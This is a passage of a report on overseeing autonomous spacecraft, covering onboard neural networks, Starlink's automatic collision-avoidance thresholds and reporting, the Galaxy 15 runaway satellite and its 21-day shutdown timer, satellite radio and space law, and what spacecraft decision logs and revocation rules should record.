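Operators can store several networks on InnoCube and load any of them by radio command. Each file is only about 105 kilobytes, so they can restore an earlier version if a new one performs badly. This lets them withdraw authority from one network without giving up learned control. An auditor therefore has to know which version was running, since two networks may respond differently to the same 39 inputs.

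A network that learns on board is harder to supervise because its parameters can change after the last ground test. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) expect operators to depend much more on watchdogs and guardrails, since onboard training leaves less opportunity to test a network before use. A watchdog such as BetterNet uses a statistical model that links one network's intermediate values to success. Retraining the network may change what those values mean, so engineers would have to fit the model again.

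The payload in *Learning in Orbit* has some protections that do not depend on understanding the network. Experimental programs run in containers with limited access to files, and two processor cores are reserved for commands from the spacecraft, so an overloaded experiment cannot block them. A separate microcontroller controls power to the main processor and can still return basic telemetry if that processor fails to start. These measures let the operator stop the experiment and find out what went wrong, but they do not detect bad pointing decisions.

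## Starlink: automatic collision avoidance across a constellation

The neural networks on InnoCube and AFRL's satellite could only turn their spacecraft, but satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's broadband network, change their orbits automatically. The network has more than 10,000 satellites in low Earth orbit, which together make more than a thousand of these manoeuvres a day. A simple rule triggers them. The harder problems are the quality of the data the rule uses and the nearby satellites whose operators may be planning their own manoeuvres.

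### How a warning leads to a manoeuvre

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. The 19th Space Defense Squadron, a US military unit, catalogues objects in orbit and checks their predicted paths for conjunctions. Operators can help by uploading two kinds of data to Space-Track.org: an ephemeris, which lists a satellite's predicted positions at future times, and a covariance, which describes how uncertain those positions are.

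SpaceX (2026) describes its part in this process in a half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the network. The main steps are:

1. SpaceX uploads the predicted path of each satellite and its uncertainty.
2. The squadron compares this path with those of other objects, in a new round of checks every eight hours.
3. If two objects will pass close to each other, SpaceX receives a Conjunction Data Message.
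4. The satellite manoeuvres if the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. It may also manoeuvre because of the predicted miss distance, but SpaceX does not publish that limit.
5. SpaceX uploads the new path, which goes through the next round of checks.

Starlink satellites don't need people to prepare their avoidance manoeuvres. SpaceX says the industry standard is to manoeuvre at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times SpaceX's own threshold. At ESA, a probability above 1 in 10,000 typically prompts several teams to start preparing a manoeuvre, according to *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026).

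SpaceX does not state how soon after a manoeuvre it uploads the new path. If the path arrives just after one round of checks, it is not checked until the next round, almost eight hours (about five orbits) later. Until then, another operator may still be planning around the old path.

### How uncertainty moves the probability across the threshold

The probability of a collision depends on the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty in both objects' positions and their size. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the line of approach, and much larger than the objects, a simple approximation is:

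P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the combined position uncertainty (one standard deviation). Doubling R makes a collision four times as likely.

Suppose R is 10 metres and the objects should miss each other by one kilometre. The table changes only the uncertainty.

| Position uncertainty | Collision probability | Above Starlink's threshold? |
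|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 5 in a billion | No |
| 300 m | 2 in a million | Yes |
| 700 m | 37 in a million | Yes |
| 5 km | 2 in a million | Yes |
| 15 km | 2 in 10 million | No |

Between the first two rows, the uncertainty grows by 100 metres and the collision probability rises more than 400-fold, to seven times the threshold, although the satellites come no closer to each other.

With very poor data the probability falls again, because the other object could be almost anywhere. At 15 kilometres the rule would leave the satellite where it is, even though there is no good reason to think it is safe. A separate limit on miss distance can cover these cases, which may be why SpaceX has one.

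An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would never manoeuvre in this example, whatever the quality of the data. For objects of this size, it would react only to predicted misses of less than about 600 metres, whereas a Starlink satellite could react to a predicted miss of 11 kilometres if the uncertainty were large enough. Starlink's lower threshold gives more protection, but it also makes many more manoeuvres depend on the quality of the predictions.

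Solar activity affects that quality because it changes air resistance at these altitudes in ways that models cannot always predict. ERR Novaator's *Starlinki tehiskaaslased peavad pea iga nädal ohtude eest põiklema*, an Estonian report on the manoeuvres, says that operators therefore cannot consistently tell a real threat from statistical noise. Satellites then use fuel to avoid collisions that would not have happened.

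### Other operators' data

SpaceX knows its own satellites' planned manoeuvres, but it depends on others for data on the paths of objects they might hit. For debris, it relies on radar tracking. For active satellites, the best source is usually the operator, who knows when the satellite will next fire its thrusters.

Some operators upload nothing for long periods, while others share a path only before a planned manoeuvre, or too late for the squadron to check it. SpaceX reports that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details. SpaceX has also received physically implausible paths, such as a suborbital trajectory for a satellite in a stable circular orbit.

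A small unannounced manoeuvre can make a prediction useless within hours. If a satellite in low orbit changes its speed by one centimetre per second along its direction of travel, it will be roughly 860 metres from its expected position eight hours later. That could remove most of the one-kilometre miss distance in the example.

An operator can also cause trouble by understating its uncertainty. If it states 200 metres when the true figure is 300, Starlink's software will calculate a collision probability of 5 in a billion instead of 2 in a million, and the satellite will not move. ECSS's rule that autonomous functions use only valid readings would not catch this error, because the reading looks normal.

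There may be no useful data at all on newly launched satellites. Rules require a collision check for the launch itself, but the squadron then takes between a day and several weeks to catalogue the new satellites and begin checking their paths. SpaceX reduces the danger from its own launches by releasing satellites at an average altitude of about 300 kilometres, where there is little other traffic, and by uploading their paths soon after release. It publishes no age limit beyond which its software must reject data on another object.

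In the six months to May 2026, SpaceX recorded 22 events in which a satellite did not lower its collision risk to the target level by manoeuvring. The company blames outside data or services for all of them.

| Cause given by SpaceX | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking | 12 |
| New satellites not yet adequately checked | 5 |
| Space-Track outage that delayed a warning | 3 |
| Another operator's path missing or inaccurate | 2 |

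That is about one event for every 9,400 manoeuvres, a low rate. But SpaceX classified the events itself, and its count could not include close approaches to untracked objects. The report names many of the other objects involved in these events, so their operators can check SpaceX's account against their own records.

The three delayed warnings are a reason to have a second warning service. The US Commerce Department is building one, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). More than 70 satellite owners and operators had joined by August 2026, but budget uncertainty had kept the system in pilot mode (Jewett, 2026, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*).

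### Who moves when both satellites can

When two operators both manoeuvre to avoid a collision, their manoeuvres can cancel each other out. If their satellites are due to pass 100 metres apart and each operator raises its satellite's path by 500 metres, the satellites will still pass 100 metres apart.

SpaceX usually avoids this problem by moving its own satellite. If it can't reach the other operator about a high-risk conjunction, it takes responsibility for the manoeuvre. Outside special agreements, other operators moved their satellites to avoid Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months.

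SpaceX typically uses a different arrangement, called "time-domain deconfliction", for satellites passing through Starlink's altitudes. The passing satellite's operator is responsible for moving it at first, and responsibility shifts to Starlink as the closest approach nears. If that operator fails to act, or reduces the risk only partly, the Starlink satellite can still move.

The handover works only if data on the other satellite's new path arrives in time. SpaceX does not publish when the handover happens, but suppose it is 12 hours before the closest approach. If the other operator moves its satellite 13 hours before, the next round of checks will include the new path at least five hours before the satellites pass. If it moves the satellite only six hours before, without notice, the next round may come after they have passed.

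These agreements also make an audit harder. Neither operator has to contact the other each time it acts, so SpaceX says it cannot accurately count how often other satellites moved. An auditor would need both operators' logs and the agreed handover time to determine which operator had authority at a given moment.

SpaceX also meets NASA regularly, and the FCC requires SpaceX to report on their cooperation. The two exchange information on launch windows, and SpaceX shares its satellites' paths and the uncertainty in them with NASA. This helps Starlink satellites pass safely through the altitude of the International Space Station.

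### What outsiders can learn from the reports

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the latest half-year, or about 1,140 a day. First-generation satellites made 65,137 of these and second-generation satellites made 142,015. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* give the totals for earlier periods.

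| Six months to the end of | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The total has quadrupled in 18 months. ERR Novaator attributes this to the larger fleet, but its figures explain only part of the increase. Starlink grew from 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in summer 2026, and the number of satellites in orbit, including Starlink, rose from about 10,000 to nearly 16,000. If conjunctions rise in proportion to both numbers, they would have increased by a factor of about 2.7. A lower threshold or less certain predictions could account for the rest. Counts from different years are therefore a poor measure of danger unless SpaceX also gives the threshold for each period.

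SpaceX names the ten objects its satellites avoided most often. All ten are satellites, four of them from the company Satellogic. The Chinese satellite Tiantie Keji prompted the most manoeuvres, 1,809, or about ten a day. But the ten together account for less than 7 per cent of the total, so better data from a few operators would not solve the problem.

The FCC asks how many conjunctions were identified and how many led to action. SpaceX reports the number of manoeuvres but not the number of conjunctions, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its software identified a conjunction but did not move the satellite. It says only that it coordinated with other operators "hundreds of times". Most of the report's 23 pages list satellites that SpaceX retired or that re-entered the atmosphere.

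An outsider auditing a single manoeuvre would need the warning that prompted it, the age of the data, the collision probability before and after, the size of the manoeuvre and the software version. The report contains none of these. SpaceX says that its satellites "nominally" use the threshold of 3 in 10 million, but doesn't explain the exceptions.

SpaceX reasonably objects that few other operators have to publish even this much, so nobody can compare its failure rate with the rest of the industry. It wants the FCC to impose the same reporting duties on every operator and to assess the quality of the trajectory data that operators share.

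### Small risks across a large fleet

According to ERR Novaator, Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, argues that Starlink's present course will eventually lead to a collision because the fleet makes so many manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre reduces the risk to about one in a million, but the remaining risks add up. With up to 100,000 communications satellites, SpaceX could be making more than a million manoeuvres a year by the end of the decade.

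Starlink satellites now manoeuvre when the collision risk exceeds 3 in 10 million. If each of one million manoeuvres a year reduced the risk to exactly that threshold, the expected number of collisions would be 0.3 a year, which implies about a 26 per cent chance of at least one. A remaining risk of one in a million after each manoeuvre would produce one collision a year on average. Many manoeuvres probably leave a much lower risk than the threshold, but the calculation omits conjunctions that fell just below it and objects nobody tracks.

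Lewis's argument is therefore sound, though its timing is uncertain. Estimating the total risk would require SpaceX to publish the remaining collision probability for every conjunction, including those for which its satellites did not move.

China's Thousand Sails network is planned for the same altitudes as Starlink. If both fleets react automatically to each other's predicted paths, a manoeuvre by one can make the other's forecast obsolete and prompt a second manoeuvre, which may create new conjunctions. Oktenli does not consider such a cascade inevitable, but points out that a choice that is safe for one fleet may not be safe for all.

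Lewis would prefer to keep such fleets at separate altitudes, but concedes this is difficult because the first company to arrive takes the best altitudes. Tommaso Sgobba, head of an international space safety association, wants regulators to require proof before launch that satellites can perform thousands of avoidance manoeuvres and carry enough fuel for them.

### Suspending automatic manoeuvres

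An operator about to make a delicate manoeuvre near a Starlink satellite may want that satellite to stay on its announced path. SpaceX's report describes no way for another operator to request this, and does not explain how SpaceX's own controllers suspend automatic manoeuvres. In the report, SpaceX does urge other operators to pause their manoeuvres when they cannot guarantee safety.

Switching off the whole system would be dangerous, because a satellite that stops avoiding collisions may stay on a collision course. By contrast, if the Perseverance team leaves AEGIS out of a plan, the rover only misses some measurements. People could not easily take over collision avoidance. If an analyst needed 30 minutes for each manoeuvre, the present fleet would require about 570 hours of work a day, or 71 people on eight-hour shifts.

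A narrower suspension would be more practical. It could cover one satellite or one conjunction for a set time, during which a named operator would be responsible for moving its satellite. Automatic authority would return when the period ended, unless the two operators agreed otherwise.

Oktenli proposes limits on the software that would apply before anyone asked for a suspension. The software could make small, reversible corrections by itself, but larger manoeuvres, or ones near protected regions, would need stronger evidence, coordination or a person's approval. Its authority would shrink as data aged, models gave conflicting results or communication with the other operator failed. Each warning would include the data's age and the model's version, which would also help an auditor.

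This would stop a satellite from making bold manoeuvres on poor evidence. But not manoeuvring also carries risk, and poor data make it hard to know which choice is safer. Oktenli would let the software carry out the safest response that people had authorized in advance for such cases. Someone would still have to determine that response for each type of conjunction and reassess it as traffic changes.

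### The approval for a million more satellites

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for up to one million data-centre satellites in orbit. At Starlink's current rate per satellite, a fleet of that size would make about 42 million avoidance manoeuvres a year, more than one a second. The actual rate could be very different, because most of the satellites would fly higher than Starlink, among different traffic.

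News accounts of the order report only a few conditions that bear on manoeuvring. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX committed to placing satellites at lower altitudes first and checking that they work before raising them. HeadTopics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay* reports that SpaceX must submit details of conjunctions twice a year. HeadTopics is a weak source because it confuses SpaceX's network with a competitor's in its headline, but the condition resembles the one that already applies to Starlink.

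The approval also covers radio links for emergency telemetry and commands, according to TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'*. The satellites would normally communicate by laser, so these links could be the operator's last way to withdraw a satellite's authority.

The strongest restriction concerns satellite disposal. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for satellites below 600 kilometres, but that SpaceX must apply for a licence change and submit a final plan before launching any that will operate higher. *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a Russian report, says the restriction applies only to satellites that SpaceX does not intend to burn up in the atmosphere. It also puts 998,240 of the satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. If IBTimes UK is right about the restriction,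 almost the entire network still needs a second approval.

The order also requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040, or the authorisation lapses. This is a kill condition for the authorisation, but it penalizes slow deployment rather than unsafe operation.

In December 2022, the FCC approved 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites SpaceX had requested and required the company to delay launches if satellite failures exceeded a threshold (Edwards, 2022, *SpaceX Gets FCC Clearance to Field 7,500 Satellites for Gen2 Starlink Constellation*). The news accounts mention no such threshold for Starmind and no limit on the number or type of automatic manoeuvres, but they may have left out technical conditions in the Starmind order.

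Amazon's satellite company Kuiper Systems, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse the application. Concerns filed with the FCC included collisions, satellites that fail before disposal and casualties on the ground. Amazon also called the project a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". The FCC rejected the petitions.

SpaceX has promised to test satellites at low altitude, where any that do not work on arrival will soon fall back into the atmosphere. This partly answers the objection about failures, but the test cannot identify satellites that will fail later. SpaceX's July report lists a second-generation Starlink satellite that lost the ability to manoeuvre at 462 kilometres. Air resistance should bring it down in about ten months. At 1,000 kilometres, the air is so thin that a dead satellite would stay in orbit far longer, and every other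 operator would have to avoid it.

SpaceX also wanted permission to move old satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead of burning them up. It submitted tests suggesting that its flexible solar panels would produce little debris in a high-speed collision, but acknowledged that batteries, electronics and engines are more dangerous. The FCC found the evidence insufficient and postponed its decision.

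## Galaxy 15 and the legal duty to be able to switch a satellite off

On 5 April 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands and sending telemetry, but kept relaying television signals. For more than eight months its operator, Intelsat, could neither steer it nor switch it off as it drifted past other companies' satellites. It disturbed other users even though it had no planner or neural network and its onboard systems had authority only to keep it pointed at the Earth, manage its power and relay signals. Radio rules require satellites to have an off switch, and space law requires governments to supervise private spacecraft, but neither duty guarantees that the switch will work.

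### An open microphone in orbit

Galaxy 15 flew in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays over one spot. US rules required it to stay within 0.05 degrees, or about 37 kilometres, of its position at 133 degrees west. Weeden (2011) explains in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* that variations in the Earth's gravity pull every satellite in this orbit east or west. Operators correct for this with thrusters, so Galaxy 15 began to drift east when it stopped taking commands.

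Galaxy 15's attitude control and solar panels still worked. Weeden compares the satellite to an open microphone because it could rebroadcast any signal it received in the C band, a frequency range many television companies use. If a ground station sent a programme to a neighbouring satellite, Galaxy 15 could also pick up the signal and relay it on the same frequency, so customers' dishes would receive two overlapping copies. Industry officials knew of no earlier uncontrolled satellite that had stayed electronically active, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zombie satellite forces other spacecraft to get out of its way*.

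Intelsat blamed an electrostatic discharge, a release of built-up static electricity, which upset the software that handled commands and telemetry. Company officials said in January 2011 that they had ruled out solar activity, SpaceNews reported. But Denig (2010), in a presentation from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, points to a large geomagnetic substorm 48 minutes before the failure, which sharply increased the particles known to charge satellites. A substorm can build up this kind of charge, so the accounts conflict less than they seem to. In Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*, Intelsat vice president Tobias Nassif says more cautiously that nobody had established a direct link to a solar flare. Galaxy 15 sent no telemetry after the failure, so investigators had little evidence to settle the question.

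### Up to 200,000 commands

According to The Space Review, Intelsat sent Galaxy 15 between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to make it move or switch off its payload, the equipment that relayed the signals. On 3 May the company tried a stronger series of signals, intended to shut down the payload by making the power system malfunction. SpaceNews reported that this failed too.

Most of the delays that usually slow a revocation from the ground were negligible for Galaxy 15. A geostationary satellite is always in view of its ground stations, and Intelsat had decided what it wanted within days. But the time the satellite would take to carry out a command had become indefinite, so more antennas or faster decisions would not have helped.

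Overloading the power system could also have shut down Galaxy 15's second payload, which relayed GPS information to aircraft for the FAA. The satellite could provide this service until about midway through its journey, when it drifted too far away and the FAA could no longer offer the expected service to air traffic in Alaska. If the overload had shut down both payloads, Alaska would have lost the service in May.

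### How the neighbours avoided interference

Intelsat worked with the operators SES, Satmex and Telesat and with the satellite's manufacturer, Orbital Sciences. They could not switch off Galaxy 15's receiver, so they tried to keep their own signals from reaching it. When it passed the SES satellite AMC-11, they sent some of AMC-11's traffic through a 19-metre antenna at Intelsat's ground station in Clarksburg, Maryland.

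A large antenna helps because it produces a narrow beam. A common rule of thumb is:

beam width in degrees ≈ 70 × wavelength / antenna diameter

Signals sent up to a C-band satellite have a wavelength of about five centimetres. A five-metre antenna therefore has a beam about 0.7 degrees wide, and a satellite 0.4 degrees from the centre would still receive the signal at about a third of its peak strength. The 19-metre antenna's beam is less than 0.2 degrees wide, so the same satellite would be well outside it.

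Galaxy 15 came within 0.4 degrees of a neighbouring satellite on two flybys. That is almost 300 kilometres in orbit, so operators worried much more about interference than about a collision. Intelsat counted 15 flybys and handled 12 of them through its own ground stations. Weeden reports 15 manoeuvres by other satellites, which may refer to the same events.

Weeden reports that interference from Galaxy 15 briefly interrupted a data feed to the US National Weather Service on 6 December. Nassif said the flybys had very little impact on service, if any, which may be fair for television. Intelsat put its operational cost at less than $1 million, though its staff worked thousands of hours on the problem. That figure does not include what the other operators spent.

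### A flat battery as a kill condition

Having failed to stop the satellite by radio, Intelsat waited for it to lose power. Its attitude depended on reaction wheels, which absorb small disturbances by changing speed. Clark (2011), in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*, gives Nassif's account of what happened when the wheels could absorb no more:

1. The satellite could no longer hold its attitude and lost its lock on the Earth and the Sun.
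2. Its solar panels stopped generating electricity, and the batteries drained.
3. Onboard software shut down the payload.
4. The command unit reset, and the satellite began accepting commands again.

Clark dates the reset to 17 December. Intelsat's *Request for Special Temporary Authority to Drift and Operate Galaxy 15* (2011), a letter to the FCC, gives 23 December and adds that the payload had shut off earlier because of power loss, so the two dates may refer to different steps. By 27 December controllers had charged the batteries and turned the satellite back towards the Earth.

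Intelsat wrote in its letter that the command unit reset "as it was designed to do". Engineers had planned for a loss of power, but not as a way to end the authority of a satellite that ignored commands, so in that sense the kill condition was an accident. The satellite had no onboard rule that would stop it transmitting for lack of commands, even after 262 days.

The reset was a poor kill condition because nobody could predict when it would happen. Engineers first expected it in August (Clark, 2010, *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15*). Time spent in the Earth's shadow slowed the build-up of momentum in the wheels (Physics Today, 2010, *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites' broadcasting ability*), and the satellite kept transmitting for about four more months. It threatened its neighbours for as long as its attitude control held. Waiting for the batteries to drain also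 risked losing the satellite for good, since equipment that has gone cold without power may not restart.

### Twenty-one days without a command

Intelsat and Orbital Sciences wrote three software patches for Galaxy 15 and other satellites of the same design, Star 2. The patches were mainly meant to keep a satellite responding to commands after a similar discharge, and to make its payload switch itself off if no specific ground command arrived for 21 days. Intelsat sent the patches to its other Star 2 satellites in October 2010, two months before it regained control of Galaxy 15. Orbital Sciences also reinforced components on satellites it had not yet launched.

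The second change is a command-loss timer that withdraws one permission. If Galaxy 15 had carried one in April 2010, its payload would have switched off by about 26 April, before the satellite entered AMC-11's position in mid-May. A shorter time limit would have protected neighbouring satellites sooner, but it would also have made a ground-station fault more likely to cut off paying customers.

Galaxy 15 lost its command and telemetry links on 10 August 2022, probably because of space weather. Intelsat regained control on 14 August and lost it again the next day, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022). Intelsat told the FCC that the satellite's timer would shut off the payload if no command arrived by 31 August.

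That date is exactly 21 days after the first loss of contact, rather than after the brief recovery. Either the commands on 14 August were not the kind that reset the timer, or the company had not updated the date it quoted. Operators need to know which commands reset the timer, because if any message could, a satellite could keep transmitting even if it failed to carry out the order to stop.

The payload stopped transmitting on 31 August. Intelsat said it had turned the payload off, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat turns off broadcast payload for wayward Galaxy 15 satellite*. Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down as satellite continues to spiral out* (2022) attributes the shutdown to the timer, which is more plausible because Intelsat had no working command link.

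The outcome was much better than in 2010. Galaxy 15 again drifted towards other operators' positions, which the timer could not prevent, but its payload was off, so those operators only had to avoid a collision. Intelsat had also moved its customers to another satellite. The first patch did not prevent a second loss of control, though the satellite was by then almost 17 years old and the cause may have been different.

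### What the radio rules require

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Article 22 of its Radio Regulations requires spacecraft to carry devices that let controllers on the ground stop their radio emissions immediately by telecommand (a command sent by radio). Governments apply the rule to companies through their licences.

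The US rule for commercial satellites is looser. *Cessation of emissions*, section 25.207 of Title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires devices that ensure "definite cessation of emissions" and gives as examples "battery life, timing devices, ground command, etc." *Space station*, section 97.207 of the same title, is stricter for amateur satellites, which must be able to stop transmitting by telecommand whenever the FCC orders it.

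| Rule | Ways to stop transmissions | Could a spacecraft with no receiver comply? |
|---|---|---|
| ITU Radio Regulations, Article 22 | Telecommand | No, on a literal reading |
| US commercial rule, 47 CFR 25.207 | Battery life, a timer, a ground command or similar | Yes, with a reliable timer |
| US amateur rule, 47 CFR 97.207 | Telecommand | No |

Galaxy 15 shows the weakness of both the telecommand rule and reliance on battery life. It had a command receiver, so its design would have met the telecommand rule. Its battery could run out, but its solar panels kept charging it for months, so battery life ensures silence only on a spacecraft that cannot recharge. The US wording also sets no deadline for silence, although eight months of interference affects a neighbouring satellite much more than 21 days does.

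### A spacecraft with no receiver

If a one-way spacecraft such as Autonomy-1 really has no receiver, a timer could satisfy section 25.207 but not the ITU's requirement for telecommand. A timer set for two years cannot end interference that starts in the first week, so a licensing authority would have only a weak argument that it achieves the purpose of the ITU rule.

One solution would be a simple receiver that can only switch off the transmitter. It would need authentication to keep strangers from using it, and a timer as a backup in case the receiver failed as Galaxy 15's command unit did.

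The FCC's new licensing system gives it a natural opportunity to decide the question. On 22 July 2026 the agency voted to replace Part 25, which contains section 25.207, with a new Part 100. FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) explains that applicants will certify compliance with the rules, and that the agency will presume compliant applications to be in the public interest. An applicant that cannot certify compliance must request a waiver and lose that presumption. A company could therefore leave out the receiver without raising the matter if the new rules accept a timer, but would have to justify the omission if they require telecommand.

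When *Ground Control to Major Reform* (Perry and Goel, 2026) described the new Part 100 rules on 30 July, the Space Bureau, the FCC office that licenses satellites, had yet to announce when they would take effect. The Bureau will also publish a chart matching each old rule to its replacement.

Part 100 creates a category for craft such as orbital transfer vehicles and lunar missions. Their operators must register with an approved tracking provider at least 30 days before launch and share the predicted path, with its uncertainty, before each manoeuvre. This sharing requirement could limit onboard autonomy more than any rule about receivers, because software that chose its own manoeuvres would have to send its plan to the ground and wait for the operator to share it before acting. All other satellite licensees will also have to share their predicted paths, which should reduce some of the data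 gaps that SpaceX complains of.

### Does supervision require live control?

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. It requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of non-governmental activities. States usually authorize these activities by issuing a licence before launch. The treaty does not specify how states must supervise them afterwards.

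Eurasia Review argues that the treaty does not require continuous control from Earth, and that a state can supervise a spacecraft by approving its limits in advance and checking later that it stayed within them. The physical limits of radio contact support this reading, because a strict duty of live control would rule out every mission that passes behind the Moon.

The opposite reading relies on the word "continuing". Supervision normally includes the ability to correct, so a state that can only watch a spacecraft misbehave is observing it rather than supervising it. This reading could allow gaps in the link, as long as someone can intervene within a time that suits the possible harm, such as minutes near a space station or weeks in an empty orbit. That version fits the treaty's wording better than either extreme, but regulators would have to decide how long a delay is acceptable.

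Galaxy 15 is an example of a satellite that a regulator could supervise but not control. Intelsat's letter cites nine FCC notices between April and early December 2010 on the company's requests to operate the satellite outside its assigned position. The FCC knew where Galaxy 15 was and what Intelsat was doing about it. It could authorize the drift, but refusing permission would not have stopped it.

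In July 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would go ahead with a certification for new kinds of mission, such as satellite servicing, that existing rules do not clearly cover. Perry and Goel report that certification is voluntary, with a presumption of approval and a decision generally promised within 120 days. A company would still need its FCC licence. Quick decisions help operators, but they make the government's powers after launch more important.

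### Why logs matter for liability

The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a state pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. For damage to another country's spacecraft in orbit, the state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. To prove fault, a claimant needs evidence of what the operator knew, what data its software had, and what each of them did.

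Suppose two satellites collide because one did not manoeuvre. Tracking data can show that it stayed on course, but not why. Its log might show that the software had received an accurate warning six hours earlier and discarded it because of a bug the operator already knew about, which would be strong evidence of fault. If the log instead showed that the other operator had supplied a false path, the blame could shift to that operator.

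The operator usually holds this evidence and may have little reason to release a log that would prove its own fault. A licence could require the operator to preserve the log after an accident and give it to the regulator. Without that requirement, the claimant may have only the tracking data and whatever the operator chooses to publish.

Fault also depends on what an operator could have foreseen. In April 2010 Intelsat could reasonably have argued that no satellite had failed in this way before. After the patches, operators of the same design knew about the danger and an inexpensive remedy. An operator that left out the 21-day timer would have found it much harder to deny fault if its satellite then caused damage. Records of rejected warnings and postponed updates can therefore matter as much as the spacecraft's telemetry.

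### European AI rules and American weapons

The European Union's AI Act requires that "high-risk" systems automatically record events throughout their lifetime and that people be able to oversee and stop them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* incorrectly states that they took full effect on 2 August 2026.

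The duties will probably apply to few satellites even then. The Act's high-risk categories include hiring tools and credit scoring but do not name spacecraft. They also include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, so software that keeps a communications network running might qualify. A program that chooses rocks to study or points a science camera almost certainly would not. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate EU Space Act, which would set common rules on the safety, resilience and environmental sustainability of space activities.

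The AI Act also exempts military systems. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. It also calls for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The directive would cover an armed interceptor in orbit, such as those planned for the US missile defence programme Golden Dome.

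A communications satellite would not, even if its software decided which military unit kept its connection in a crisis. The Space Review treats this as a serious gap, because software can make such choices in milliseconds under rules that people wrote months earlier. It proposes that defence contracts name an authority who can override the software in an emergency and be accountable for the result, with the legal basis settled beforehand. This would make clear who may revoke the software's authority, but the contract would also have to require a way to enforce a revocation if the satellite stopped accepting commands.

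## What a spacecraft's decision log should contain

A law or contract can require an operator to keep a log without specifying what each entry must contain. The most detailed lists of what to record come from computer security, where investigators need to know who gave a command and whether they had permission. Two essays and a technical paper from 2026 cover what those lists leave out, mainly the information and alternatives behind a decision that software made on its own.

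### Security requirements from SPARTA

The *SPARTA User Guide* from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit US research organisation, introduces a catalogue of cyber threats to spacecraft and defences against them. It is for spacecraft developers and for buyers who write security requirements into contracts. The requirements are templates, and each project fills in details such as time limits. They show what security specialists want in a log, but not that any spacecraft has produced such a log.

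The Aerospace Corporation wants the spacecraft to record the type, time, place, source and outcome of each security-related event. For a privileged or hazardous command, the record should also include the command and the people who approved it. Privileged commands include those that change encryption keys, reconfigure flight software or fire thrusters. The Aerospace Corporation says the audit trail should name the person or process that issued such a command, so it covers commands from onboard software as well as from people.

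The spacecraft should attach a reason code to every command it accepts or rejects. The code might show that a value was out of range or that the spacecraft was in the wrong mode. If controllers order a planner to stop and it keeps running, they can then tell whether the spacecraft rejected the order or never received it.

The strictest rule, in The Aerospace Corporation's *Masquerading as an authorized entity in order to gain access/Insider Threat*, requires two independent cryptographic approvals before the spacecraft carries out a command with unrecoverable consequences, and a record that links both approvers to the command. Onboard software that has to act within seconds cannot wait for two people, so an operator would have to keep these commands out of the software's delegated authority or have two people approve them in advance for defined conditions.

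### Revocations and overrides

Several of these requirements cover changes in permission. In the table, an identity is an account or key that the spacecraft recognises.

| Event | What the spacecraft must do | What it must record |
|---|---|---|
| A revoked identity sends a command | Refuse it | Each refusal |
| Somebody overrides the access controls | Allow this only in defined emergencies, and restore normal controls when the emergency ends or a timeout expires | Time, origin, justification code, affected functions and how the override ended |
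| Somebody enables a maintenance function | Limit it to a set time and mode, and disable it after a timeout or reset | Each switch-on and switch-off |

The catalogue applies these rules mainly to people and ground stations, but engineers could also give a planner its own identity. The operator could then revoke the planner's permission to fire the thrusters while leaving fault protection's permission in place. The log of refused commands would show whether the planner kept sending thruster commands after the revocation.

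The spacecraft must enforce a revocation within a set time of receiving it. This limits only the last part of the delay, because the operator may already have waited hours for data and a pass.

During an override, the spacecraft must tag all its telemetry and logs to show that the override is active. Suppose controllers let the software use a normally forbidden set of thrusters for 30 minutes, and it fires them after 12. Without the tag, an auditor might mistake the firing for a violation. The extra permission ends after 30 minutes, even if the spacecraft has lost contact. The Aerospace Corporation's *Attempting access to an access-controlled system resulting in unauthorized access* requires encryption and authentication to stay on throughout the override, so that an emergency does not give outsiders access to the spacecraft.

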